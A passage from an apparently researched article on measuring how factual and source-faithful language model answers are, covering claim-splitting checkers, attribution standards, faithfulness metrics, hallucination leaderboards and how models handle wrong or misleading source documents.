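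Researchers still use all four methods for comparison. *ElementCheck* (2026) includes SAFE, VeriScore and VeriFact among its baselines, along with FaStFact, which saves money by skipping the evidence search for some claims the checking model is already confident about. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the checker.

### Claims cut from their sentences

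Splitting an answer into claims makes errors easy to locate, but a claim can change its meaning when it is taken out of its sentence. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model wrote that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE left out the condition and extracted only the claim that the price could drop by 20–50% or more, which is much more alarming than what the model wrote.

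Liu and colleagues asked four annotators to examine 451 claims that SAFE had extracted, and found that about one in eight was incomplete. Half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition, like the one about gold, and 38% were unclear about who or what they described.

VeriFact tested whether incomplete claims affect scores by taking answers in which they were common, having annotators complete the claims by hand, and running the checker on both versions. The label changed for 24.9% of the completed claims. The number of supported claims fell sharply and the number of contradicted ones rose, so the missing context had mostly inflated the models' scores. Even after VeriFact's own repairs, 22.5% of its claims from these difficult answers were still incomplete, compared with 56.7% of SAFE's.

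A checker can also confuse two people who share a name. Gunjal and Durrett describe an answer about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson which claims that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. An athlete of the same name won a medal there. A checker given only "Ann Jansson won a medal" will find good evidence about the athlete and mark the false claim about the footballer as supported.

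The obvious remedy is to add context to each claim, but too much context can make the claim harder to verify. In an example from Gunjal and Durrett, the claim gives Jansson's nationality, sport, club and exact date of birth, which leaves no doubt about who she is. But few documents about her mention her date of birth, so the checker may reject a true claim because it can't find evidence for a detail nobody asked about. If the date is wrong, the checker may reject the whole claim, and the evaluator won't know which part failed.

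Gunjal and Durrett estimated how often extra context could cause this by generating articles that supported a claim's main point but left out one of the added details. From an automatic test and their own reading of the cases it flagged, they estimated that the problem affected roughly 2% of claims with SAFE's rewriting instructions and 10% with a simpler prompt. They recommend "molecular facts", which contain just enough context to make the meaning unambiguous, such as "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer".

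Some sentences can't be repaired in this way because they have two plausible readings and the surrounding text doesn't show which one the writer meant. Claimify, a tool described in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), flags such sentences. That seems better than choosing one reading without saying so, since the verdict may depend on the choice.

### True claims that tell a false story

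Even if every claim is complete and true, the answer as a whole can be false. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked a model for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has pages for two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. The model combined them into one man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography, so the biography's FActScore is 100%, although no such man existed.

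Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people share, gave language models retrieved Wikipedia passages, and found that four open models tended to merge people who shared a name. They proposed a stricter score, D-FActScore, which groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and checks each group against one person's page. A biography that merged three men called John Hemming scored 100% on FActScore but 71% on D-FActScore.

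D-FActScore deals with mixed-up identities but not with the order of events. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, shuffled the events in summaries of books and television episodes and had a language model turn each shuffled list into a smooth story. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, the two break up, and she later goes out with John. The shuffled version puts her going out with John first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

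Zheng and colleagues then measured how often an evaluator scored a correct summary above a shuffled one. FActScore did so 50.5% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The same language model reached 64.2% when it read the summary whole instead of claim by claim. These experiments compared summaries with their source texts, not with the world, but the weakness comes from splitting the text into claims, so it should apply to both kinds of check.

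The shuffled story seems to contain a falsehood, because it implies that the outing came before the violence. But no item on the list of claims states the order, so the checker never examines it. VeriFact's extra claims about time and cause should catch some of these cases. Zheng and colleagues built a score that checks the order of events directly, and it beat the other claim-by-claim methods by over 8%.

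### Unsupported claims and false claims

A precision of 80% means that the checker didn't find support for 20% of the claims, though those claims may still be true.

Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. For 13, a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted the claim. Seven were missing from pages where the annotators would have expected them. Five were matters of opinion, often copied from quotations in Wikipedia, and three were the annotators' mistakes. One was irrelevant to the person being described, and in the last case Wikipedia was inconsistent.

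The seven missing claims are the hardest to interpret. One was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934), but neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions it. Since Wikipedia is fairly thorough about film credits, the claim is probably false. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has given money to charity. His page doesn't mention that either, but Wikipedia doesn't record many people's donations, so the claim could still be true.

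The gap is wider with web searches and more varied questions. Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims using up to ten search results for each. The results supported 176 claims (55%), contradicted nine (2.8%) and left 135 undecided. Even if every supported claim is true and every contradicted claim is false, the share of false claims could be anywhere from 2.8% to 45%. Their metric, VeriScore, still labels both contradicted and undecided claims "unsupported", because so few claims were contradicted and the models they tried did worse with three labels.

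Some of the undecided claims were too vague to look up, such as one about an unnamed systematic review of nicotine research. Others joined two things that no search result mentioned together. One answer claimed that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and Song and colleagues searched extensively but found nothing for or against it. Claims about causes are also hard to check. A search can confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship in 1968 and that people regard him as a great martial artist, but not that the win "solidified" his reputation.

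This lowers the scores of answers with unusual or explanatory content. A model that recites dates from an encyclopedia will score higher than one that explains why something happened, even if both are right. VeriFact uses separate labels for "contradicted" and "undecided" claims, which is more informative, and evaluators should probably report both.

### Results for recent models

Web search affects factuality scores so much that a score means little unless the reader knows whether the model could search. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models answer people's requests for information, therefore runs GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both with and without web search.

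OpenAI gave figures for both conditions in a system card, a document that a developer publishes about a new model's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out on August 7, 2025. Its charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, give these error rates for gpt-5-thinking, the version for harder problems:

| Prompts | Without search | With search |
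|---|---|---|
| LongFact, questions about concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, questions about particular things | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |

LongFact is the set of prompts that accompanied SAFE. Search helped most with the biographies, presumably because they depend on many small details. For comparison, about 42% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies in 2023 had no support in Wikipedia. The checking methods differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but models have clearly become much more accurate.

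GPT-5's 3.7% is surprising because, without search, the model was wrong on 46% of the SimpleQA Verified questions it attempted. The difference is probably because a model writing a biography can include only facts it can state reliably, while each SimpleQA Verified question requires a particular obscure fact. Wei and colleagues left open whether accuracy on short questions predicts accuracy in long answers, and these two figures suggest that neither is a good substitute for the other.

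People's everyday questions produced more errors than the prepared prompts. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, another chart from the August 2025 card, reports that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's. Major errors appeared in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers and 20.6% of GPT-4o's. The newer model also made slightly more correct claims per answer, 7.2 against 6.8, so it didn't become more accurate just by writing less.

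A typical answer contains seven or eight claims, so an error rate of 4.5% means roughly one wrong claim for every three answers. Far fewer than one in three answers contained a major error, so most of the mistakes must have been minor or concentrated in a few answers.

A later card covers GPT-5.2. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI used an AI grader with web access and found that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its answers contained a major error. In the same comparison, GPT-5's rates were 1.1% and 7.3%, whereas in the August 2025 card they were 4.5% and 4.8%. OpenAI evidently changed the prompts, the grader or the conditions in between, so the fall from 4.5% to 0.8% does not measure how much the models improved.

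## Checking an answer against the source it was given

Faithfulness is easier to check than factuality in one respect, because the evaluator already has all the evidence. The evaluator only has to decide whether the source supports each claim, without searching the web or working out whether a claim with no evidence is false or just obscure. This is still difficult, because a good answer usually rewords and condenses the source.

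### What it means for a source to support a claim

Researchers call this kind of support entailment. A source entails a claim if someone who read the source and trusted it would accept the claim. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test for this by putting "according to the source" in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree with the resulting sentence.

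One of their examples is a passage that says George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, in November 1968. The passage doesn't mention his age, but it entails that he was 25 when the album came out.

It is less clear how much background knowledge a reader may bring to the source. Another passage gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King*, which add up to 558 minutes. To accept 558 minutes as the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, a reader has to know that these are its three films and assume that all the times are for the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues list this as a hard case because background knowledge varies from person to person.

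A claim that the source doesn't entail either contradicts it or adds to it, so a check has three possible outcomes. These claims about the swimming pool's leaflet show all three:

| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A ticket costs £6 | Supported |
| You can swim without booking | Contradicted |
| The lockers take a £1 coin | Absent from the source |

Establishing that a claim is absent from the source takes the most work. One line of the leaflet refutes the claim about booking, but an evaluator has to read the whole leaflet to be sure it doesn't mention lockers. This is a serious problem with long contracts, because a checker that processes only part of the text may label a supported claim as absent.

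### The attribution standard

Rashkin and colleagues made their test part of a standard called "Attributable to Identified Sources". A system meets the standard if it makes a clear statement and supplies the passages behind it, and a reader would agree that the statement holds according to those passages.

Clarity is a separate condition because an answer in a conversation may depend on earlier turns. The evaluator has to read "He was 25 years old" as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released". Replacing "He" with Harrison's name isn't enough, because the sentence still wouldn't specify when he was 25.

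Human annotators apply the standard in two stages. They first see the answer and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and say whether they understand the whole answer. If they do, they see the source and say whether it supports everything in the answer. Hiding the source at first stops them from using it to make sense of a vague answer. Five people judge each answer, and the majority decides.

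The first stage can matter more than the second. In a trial with 200 conversational questions, annotators understood only 43% of the answers from a small, early Google model. The source supported 82.6% of the answers they understood, so only about 36% of all the answers passed both stages. Reporting the 82.6% alone would be very misleading.

Under this strict standard, an answer fails if it contains a single unsupported detail, uses misleading wording or leaves out important context. Rashkin and colleagues leave the question of whether the source is right to a separate check on its quality.

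### Checking by question and answer

Researchers have also looked for automatic substitutes for these annotators. The crudest method is to count words. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) proposes K-Precision, the share of the words in an answer that also appear in the source. K-Precision matched human judgements better than the other word-counting measures in the study. But it could give full marks to "the pool shuts on Sundays" even though the leaflet gives Sunday opening hours, because all of the answer's words appear in the leaflet.

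Question-answering checks, which researchers developed for summaries and dialogue around 2020 and 2021, compare facts instead of words. One example is Q², which works roughly like this:

1. A program picks out a phrase in the answer, such as "£6".
2. It writes a question that the phrase answers, such as "How much does a ticket cost?"
3. A second program answers the question using only the source.
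4. The checker compares the two answers.

If the price in the claim matches the price in the source, the source supports the claim. If the source gives a different price, it contradicts the claim, and if it gives no price, the claim is absent from the source. A person can also read the questions used in the check to see what went wrong.

A mistake at any step spoils the result. The first program may write a vague question, or the second may miss an answer that is in the source. The method also checks only what its questions cover, so a question about the ticket price won't reveal that the model described a child's ticket as an adult's.

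### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a program, usually quite small, that estimates whether a source entails a claim without using questions. Developers train it on pairs of texts labeled for whether the first entails the second.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes how these classifiers developed. SummaC (2022) scored each sentence of a summary against each sentence of the document and combined the scores. That approach has trouble with the claim about Harrison's age, because his date of birth is in one sentence and the album's release date is in another. AlignScore (2023) compared larger chunks of text and was trained on several related tasks. MiniCheck (2024) used artificial errors written by GPT-4 to make up for a shortage of training examples.

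Vectara, which sells tools for answering questions from documents, has its own classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). It scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the company counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. One public version has only 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it can process thousands of summaries with little compute.

A developer can't tell from a single score which claim failed, or whether the source contradicted it or just didn't mention it. Length can also be a problem. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* tried HHEM-2.1 but left it out of the main results because the model's limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) cut off the longer answers and references.

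### Judge models and the RAGAS ratio

Judge models can follow written instructions, so they need no special training to check an answer against its source. In some evaluations, such as Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, the judge assesses the whole answer at once, while in others it checks one claim at a time.

The best-known claim-by-claim method comes from Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, a toolkit for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents. As in a factuality check, a language model first splits the answer into short statements. It then compares each statement with the source, writes a brief explanation and gives a verdict of yes or no. If $S$ is the set of statements and $V$ is the set that the judge finds supported, the faithfulness score is

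$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

This is the same calculation as factual precision, with the source in place of the world.

This worked example uses a made-up checklist from the study of advice to students. To study in Country X, an applicant needs a passport, a letter of acceptance, proof of financial support, a completed form and, if applicable, a biometrics receipt. The authorities may request a police certificate in specific cases. The applicant does not need travel insurance or pre-booked accommodation.

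Suppose a model answers: "You need a passport, a letter of acceptance, proof of financial support and a medical certificate. You must also buy travel insurance." A judge should reach these verdicts:

| Statement | Relation to the checklist | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| You need a passport | Supported | Yes |
| You need a letter of acceptance | Supported | Yes |
| You need proof of financial support | Supported | Yes |
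| You need a medical certificate | Absent | No |
| You must buy travel insurance | Contradicted | No |

The score is 3/5, or 0.6. The medical certificate is a plausible extra, which the study calls over-specification. The insurance claim plainly contradicts the source, but both errors lower the score by the same amount because the judge answers only yes or no. A developer who wants to tell the two apart has to ask the judge for three labels.

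Small changes in wording also matter. "You need a police certificate" would fail unless it added "if the authorities ask for one", because the checklist requires the certificate only in that case.

Es and colleagues tested the method on pairs of answers about recent events, one written with the relevant Wikipedia page and one without. In 95% of pairs, the higher-scoring answer was also the one human annotators preferred, though the two answers were fairly easy to tell apart.

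Under the attribution standard, the answer about Country X would fail. The gap between a ratio and a pass-or-fail result grows with the length of the answer. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being unsupported, an answer with ten claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, since $1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 0.26$. Two companies could then correctly describe the same model in different ways, one advertising it as 97% faithful and the other reporting that about a quarter of its answers were unfaithful.

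The choice of measure can also change which models look best. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* scored the same answers with the RAGAS ratio and with ANAH v2, which labels each segment of an answer as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Google's Gemini models had the best RAGAS scores. Models that reason at length before answering tended to score lower on RAGAS because they added requirements that weren't in the references, but OpenAI's reasoning models were among the best on ANAH v2.

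### When a true addition is an error

Some of the claims that fail these checks are true. In an example from *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, a user asks where the band One Direction is from. The model answers with London, which is in the supplied text. It also adds Mullingar, the Irish town where one member grew up, which the text doesn't mention. The paper rates the answer as correct but only partly faithful.

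Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, measured how much such additions affect a model's score. Ten models each summarized the same 75 short passages, and people marked the unsupported parts of all 750 summaries. An error was "unwanted" if it contradicted the passage or added something that was neither supported nor true. It was "benign" if common knowledge or sound reasoning backed it up and a reader would accept it. It was "questionable" if people might reasonably disagree about whether it was an error.

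The table gives the percentage of summaries with at least one error for four of the models, first counting only unwanted errors and then adding the other kinds:

| Model | Unwanted only | With questionable | With benign as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0 | 53.3 | 61.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0 | 61.3 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3 | 78.7 | 85.3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from joint third of the ten models to seventh when benign additions count as errors. On the strictest count, it scores almost as badly as Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, although far fewer of its summaries would mislead a reader.

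These percentages are much higher than a user would normally see, because Bao and colleagues chose passages where automatic detectors disagreed about the summaries, and some passages were written to trick models. The boundary between the labels is also uncertain. Annotators agreed fairly well on which summaries were clean and which had unwanted errors, but much less on the cases in between. In some batches, their labels agreed no better than chance before they discussed them.

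Legal summaries need the same strict rule as the medical records that Duong and colleagues discuss. Suppose a model summarises an English lease and adds that the landlord must protect the deposit in an approved scheme. The addition should count as an error, even though it may well be the law, because a reader will assume that it is a term of the lease, and a lawyer who relied on the summary might cite a clause that doesn't exist.

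Es and colleagues also argue for strictness in law because the information keeps changing. A rule that a model learned in training may since have gone out of date, whereas a developer can replace an old document with a new one.

Answers to open questions don't need such a rule. Mullingar isn't in the source, so the evaluator should check it against real-world facts rather than penalise the answer for including it.

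The student's question falls in between because it is open, but the student will use the answer as an official checklist and may pay for every item on it. A requirement that the reference doesn't list should therefore count as an error, unless the answer makes clear that it comes from outside the reference and that the student should confirm it.

The same distinction applies when the source doesn't contain the answer. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* counts declining to answer when the passages are irrelevant as part of faithfulness, and found that the models of 2023 often answered anyway. Declining is right for a tool that must keep to a company's documents, but a general assistant would often be more helpful if it said that the documents don't cover the question and then answered from general knowledge.

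### How often recent models depart from their sources

Tamber and colleagues give some of the most useful figures, because they cover several tasks. Their judge, FaithJudge, sees other models' answers based on the same source, with errors that people have marked, before it grades a new answer. The tasks were summarising articles, answering questions from passages, and writing an overview of a business from structured data such as its opening hours. These are the percentages of answers with unfaithful content for four of the 12 models in the published ranking:

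| Model | Hard summaries | Other summaries | Questions | Business overviews | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 40.3 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.9 | 14.7 | 9.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4 | 12.7 | 12.2 | 51.3 | 28.4 |

The hard summaries use passages from *FaithBench*. For the other tasks, Tamber and colleagues kept only sources on which at least one earlier model had made a mistake, so those rates are probably somewhat high as well. The figures also include a few answers that were invalid for other reasons, such as failing to summarise the article.

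The task matters as much as the model. Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ordinary summaries but made errors in half of its business overviews. A company choosing a model should therefore look at results for its own kind of task rather than the overall ranking.

In late 2025 Vectara updated its public leaderboard, which ranks models by how often their summaries contain content the source text doesn't support. The top models had similar scores on the old test, which used about 1,000 mostly short articles. The new test uses more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, including a reference manual for an electronic device.

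The instructions tell each model to use only the passage, to make no inferences, and to keep the summary within 20% of the passage's length. HHEM then scores the summary. Refusals don't count as errors, so the company reports the share of articles each model summarised and charts only models that summarised at least 95%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate of hallucinated summaries, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, was at 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles and generally rose with length.

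Surprisingly, these capable models did worse than a cheap one. Reasoning may be part of the explanation, since they all reason before answering and the study of advice to students also found that reasoning models tended to add unsupported details. It can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model and came first in the FaithJudge ranking. The rules may also contribute, because even a sound inference breaks the instruction not to infer, and a classifier with a single score can't separate a benign addition from a harmful one. The published rates don't show how many of the stronger models' errors would mislead a reader.

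A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a summary is good, either. Tamber and colleagues point out that a model could avoid hallucinations entirely by copying the article. The length limit on the new leaderboard rules out copying all of it, but a model could still copy the opening paragraphs and get a perfect score.

Faithfulness can also be high when the answers are poor. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 200 questions about Cambodian telecommunications documents. The models' average RAGAS faithfulness ranged from 0.556 to 0.859, but their factual correctness was only 0.217 to 0.380. Factual correctness measures how well an answer's statements match an expert's answer, and penalises omissions as well as errors. The most faithful model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 0.303 on correctness.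 The older Qwen3-8B had the highest correctness score, although its faithfulness was lower, at 0.780.

The search step probably explains much of the gap. It gave the models three passages for each question, and the right passage was among them only 28.5% of the time. A model that stuck closely to those passages would often have been faithful to text that didn't contain the answer.

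## When the source given to the model is wrong

A model can read a document accurately and still mislead the user, because the document may be wrong. If last year's swimming pool leaflet gives the price as £6 and the price is now £7, the answer "£6" is faithful but out of date, while "£7" is true but unfaithful. As with the misprinted Taylor Swift album title, neither repeating the source nor silently correcting it is both true and faithful.

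Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the model learned one answer in training and the text it is given has another. The model can't directly check which is right, and it can't safely default to what it learned. If the user had pasted in this year's leaflet and the model had learned last year's price, "correcting" the leaflet would introduce an error.

### Which side models take

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested models both when the document was wrong and when the model's own answer was wrong. They had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions from pages about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. They then altered the answer in each page by varying amounts, and asked six models each question with and without a page. Testing both cases matters because if every document were false, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring them all.

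These are the results for four of the models (in percent):

| Model | Took the page's answer when only the model's own was right | Took the page's answer when only the page was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 84.1 |

Claude Opus resisted false pages about twice as often as GPT-4o and accepted correct pages as often as GPT-4o did, so a model can be better at resisting false sources without rejecting more correct ones.

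Models were less likely to accept a source's answer the further it was from the truth, and more likely to accept it when they were unsure of their own. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the page. It switched when the page listed 30 mg or 45 mg, and kept its answer when the page listed 3 mg or 300 mg. Readers are also less likely to notice an error like 45 mg than one like 3 mg or 300 mg.

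This pattern may explain why FaithEval, a test that Ming and colleagues published in 2024, seems to show the opposite. FaithEval has 4,992 questions with passages, according to *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that includes it. Some passages don't contain the answer, and the model should reply that it is unknown. Others disagree with each other, and the model should report the conflict. The rest contradict common sense, as in the FaithEval paper's title, which gives the example of a moon made of marshmallows, and the model should answer as the passage does. Bang and colleagues report that models often fall back on common knowledge when a passage contradicts it. FaithEval marks that as a failure, whereas *ClashEval* would mark it as a success.

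Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, share *ClashEval*'s idea of success and call it situated faithfulness: giving the correct answer whether or not the source is correct. Their score averages accuracy with true sources and accuracy with false ones:

$$SF = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{true}} + \text{Acc}_{\text{false}}}{2}$$

The name is slightly confusing, because a model earns half of this score by departing from its source. The score measures how factual the model's answers are, whether its source is right or wrong.

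One of their datasets uses real mistakes from Reddit posts. GPT-4o answered 84.1% of the questions correctly with no source, 94.9% with a correct source and 12.5% with the mistaken post. The model had been told to use the supplied text, though, so some of the drop comes from following that instruction rather than from being misled by the post.

Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested newer models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film. Before each question, the model was given a sentence stating a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed that sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When Claude and GPT-5.5 had first given their own answers in the same conversation, they followed the sentence about 85% of the time, and about 71% for the best-known subjects.

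These rates look worse than they are, partly because the five models in the experiment got only 40% to 62% of the questions right without the sentence, so in many cases they had no correct answer to abandon. Also, nothing in the prompt suggested that the sentence might be unreliable.

The instruction mattered more than anything else. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 12%. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, whose weights anyone can download, responded less to this instruction and still followed the document 51% and 71% of the time. Developers can therefore largely control whether the leading models rely on the document or on their own knowledge.

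Earlier studies disagree partly because they made their false documents in different ways. Jeripity Venkata contrasts Longpre and colleagues (2021), whose models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time, with Xie and colleagues (2024), whose models followed the document about 96% of the time. Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage no longer fitted, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer.

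A source can also mislead without containing anything false, for example by giving accurate information about a different year from the one in the question. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of passage with a false one on 959 multiple-choice questions. If a question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, the accurate passage gives the 2016 wage and labels it 2016, while the false passage gives the same figure but labels it 2015.

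On questions they had answered correctly with no passage, six fairly small models gave the tempting wrong answer in 29.3% of cases after the misplaced passage and 75.4% after the false one. Without one model, OLMo-2-13B, the first figure falls to 20.6%. Adding a correct passage almost eliminated the errors from misplaced passages, but false passages still misled the models in 21.0% of cases.

In a separate check, the models identified only 62.4% of the misplaced passages as not applying to the question. Even when a model identified the mismatch, it had still picked the wrong answer about a fifth of the time.

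*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found much the same with three other small models. Of the answers they gave after a misleading passage, 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 36.2% were wrong in some other way and 4.3% were right.

Other studies found that models sometimes rely on their own knowledge when the source is bad. *IRB* (2026), a method for generating factuality tests, found that leading models favored their own knowledge when they knew the answer and the search step returned the wrong documents. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a study of answers to scientific questions, found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered mostly from their own knowledge when the retrieved text was noisy. Their faithfulness scores fell sharply, yet they beat the study's more cautious system on the official leaderboard.

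These findings are probably compatible. A search that goes wrong often returns text about something else, which doesn't contradict the model's memory, whereas a planted passage answers the exact question. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), which shows models a popular misconception, describes this kind of test as a deliberate worst case. Planted passages therefore show how strongly a bad source can influence a model, but they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary search will do so.

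### Pushing a model towards its source

Some developers want a model to follow its source more closely. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, do this without retraining, by changing how the model picks each word. A model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The method raises the scores of tokens that appear in the source:

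1. List the tokens in the source, leaving out the instructions and the question.
2. Run the model once with the source and once without it, and compare the two sets of probabilities for the next token. The difference, $D$, runs from 0 (identical) to 1.
3. Set the size of the boost. It is larger when the source changes the model's prediction more:

$$\delta = \delta_{\min} + (\delta_{\max} - \delta_{\min}) \cdot D$$

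4. At each step of writing, estimate how relevant each source token is. This combines how much attention the model is paying to the token with how close its meaning is to the rest of the source.
5. Multiply the boost by the token's relevance, relative to the average, and add the result to its score.
6. Convert the scores into probabilities, pick a token and return to step 4.

Simpler versions skip step 4 and give every source token the same boost, and the simplest also fixes its size in advance.

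Suppose the model is about to write the ticket price. It assigns a probability of 60% to "7", the price it learned in training, and 40% to "6", the price in the leaflet. A boost of 1 multiplies the odds of "6" by $e$, or about 2.7, which raises its probability to 64%. The method doesn't check whether the leaflet is right, so the boost prevents an error if the leaflet is current but causes one if it is last year's.

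The boost also acts on words rather than claims, so, like K-Precision, it can favour a false sentence built from the leaflet's own words.

The method works best when the source adds to what the model knows. On such questions, Llama3-8B reached 73.4% accuracy with the method, compared with 66.8% for the best rival. Human raters gave the method's outputs 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 4.03 for the next best.

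Context-fidelity boosting did much worse on NQ-Swap, a set of questions in which the passage gives a false substitute for the correct answer. The answer key contains the same substitute, so a high score means that the model often repeated something false. AdaCAD, a rival method, scored 86.5% with Llama3-8B, while the versions of context-fidelity boosting scored 32% to 35%. Zhang and colleagues treat the low scores as a weakness, which is fair if the aim is to follow the source, but AdaCAD's score would alarm someone who wants the truth.

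Zhang and colleagues didn't score answers against real-world facts, so the harm from a false source is an inference from how the method works. The inference is safe because the method raises the probability of words in the source whether they are true or false.

### Obeying, correcting and weighing

A developer could tell the model to always follow the source. This is the right policy when the question is about the document itself, as with a lease or a medical record. If a record shows that a patient received 45 mg of olanzapine, a model that "corrects" this to the 30 mg maximum in its summary would hide a possible overdose from the next doctor.

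If a model follows the source when answering a general question, it passes the source's mistakes on to the user. Correcting the source avoids this only if the model's own knowledge is right. If the model doesn't mention the correction, it also leaves the reader with a false idea of what the document contains. The swimmer who reads "£7" has no reason to suspect that the rest of the leaflet may be out of date.

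Wang and colleagues tried a more careful instruction, telling models to use only passages that applied to the question and to decline if there were none or if the passages conflicted. When models were given only a misplaced passage, tempting wrong answers fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but right answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0% because the models now mostly declined. Tracking only the wrong answers would have missed this loss. Accuracy with a correct passage also fell, from 98.7% to 91.3%.

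A third policy is to weigh the source against the model's memory and use whichever seems more reliable. Huang and colleagues tested several ways of doing this. In one, a rule selects the model's own answer if the model's confidence is above a threshold, and the source's answer otherwise. In another, the model is warned that the source may be wrong and has to judge for itself. On the Reddit questions, this warning raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy with false posts from 12.5% to 79.0%, and lowered its accuracy with correct sources only from 96.0% to 91.5%.

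Weaker models can reach the right answer in their reasoning and still give a wrong one. When asked which city Richard Daley led as mayor for 21 years, Llama-3-8B wrote that he was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but it answered Philadelphia because the false document it was given was so detailed.

Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, let the user's aim decide how much weight the source gets. Their method compares the model's predictions under the original prompt, under a prompt to follow the source, and from memory alone. It then adjusts the probability of each possible next token $v$:

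$$p(v) \propto p_{\text{user}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{source}}(v)}{p_{\text{memory}}(v)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The method favours the source when $\lambda$ is positive and memory when it is negative. It starts with 90% trust in the source if the user asked for strict adherence, and 30% if the user asked for the truth. It then shifts towards the source or memory, whichever gives the more confident prediction, and intervenes only where the two disagree. A separate check can replace the whole answer with the remembered one if the evidence for it is strong enough.

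Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of the NQ-Swap questions correctly with no passage. Its accuracy fell to 42.0% when given a false passage, even with a prompt to be sceptical, and the method raised it to 77.0%. When the user asked for strict adherence to the passage, the method increased how often the model followed false passages from 63.0% to 81.0%. In truth-seeking mode, the method also made the model rely less on good sources, and accuracy on a set of questions with correct passages fell from 94.2% to 87.8%.

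This is a sensible compromise, but confidence is only a proxy for reliability. A model can be confident in outdated information, or it can have no stored information to compare with the source.

### A disease that does not exist

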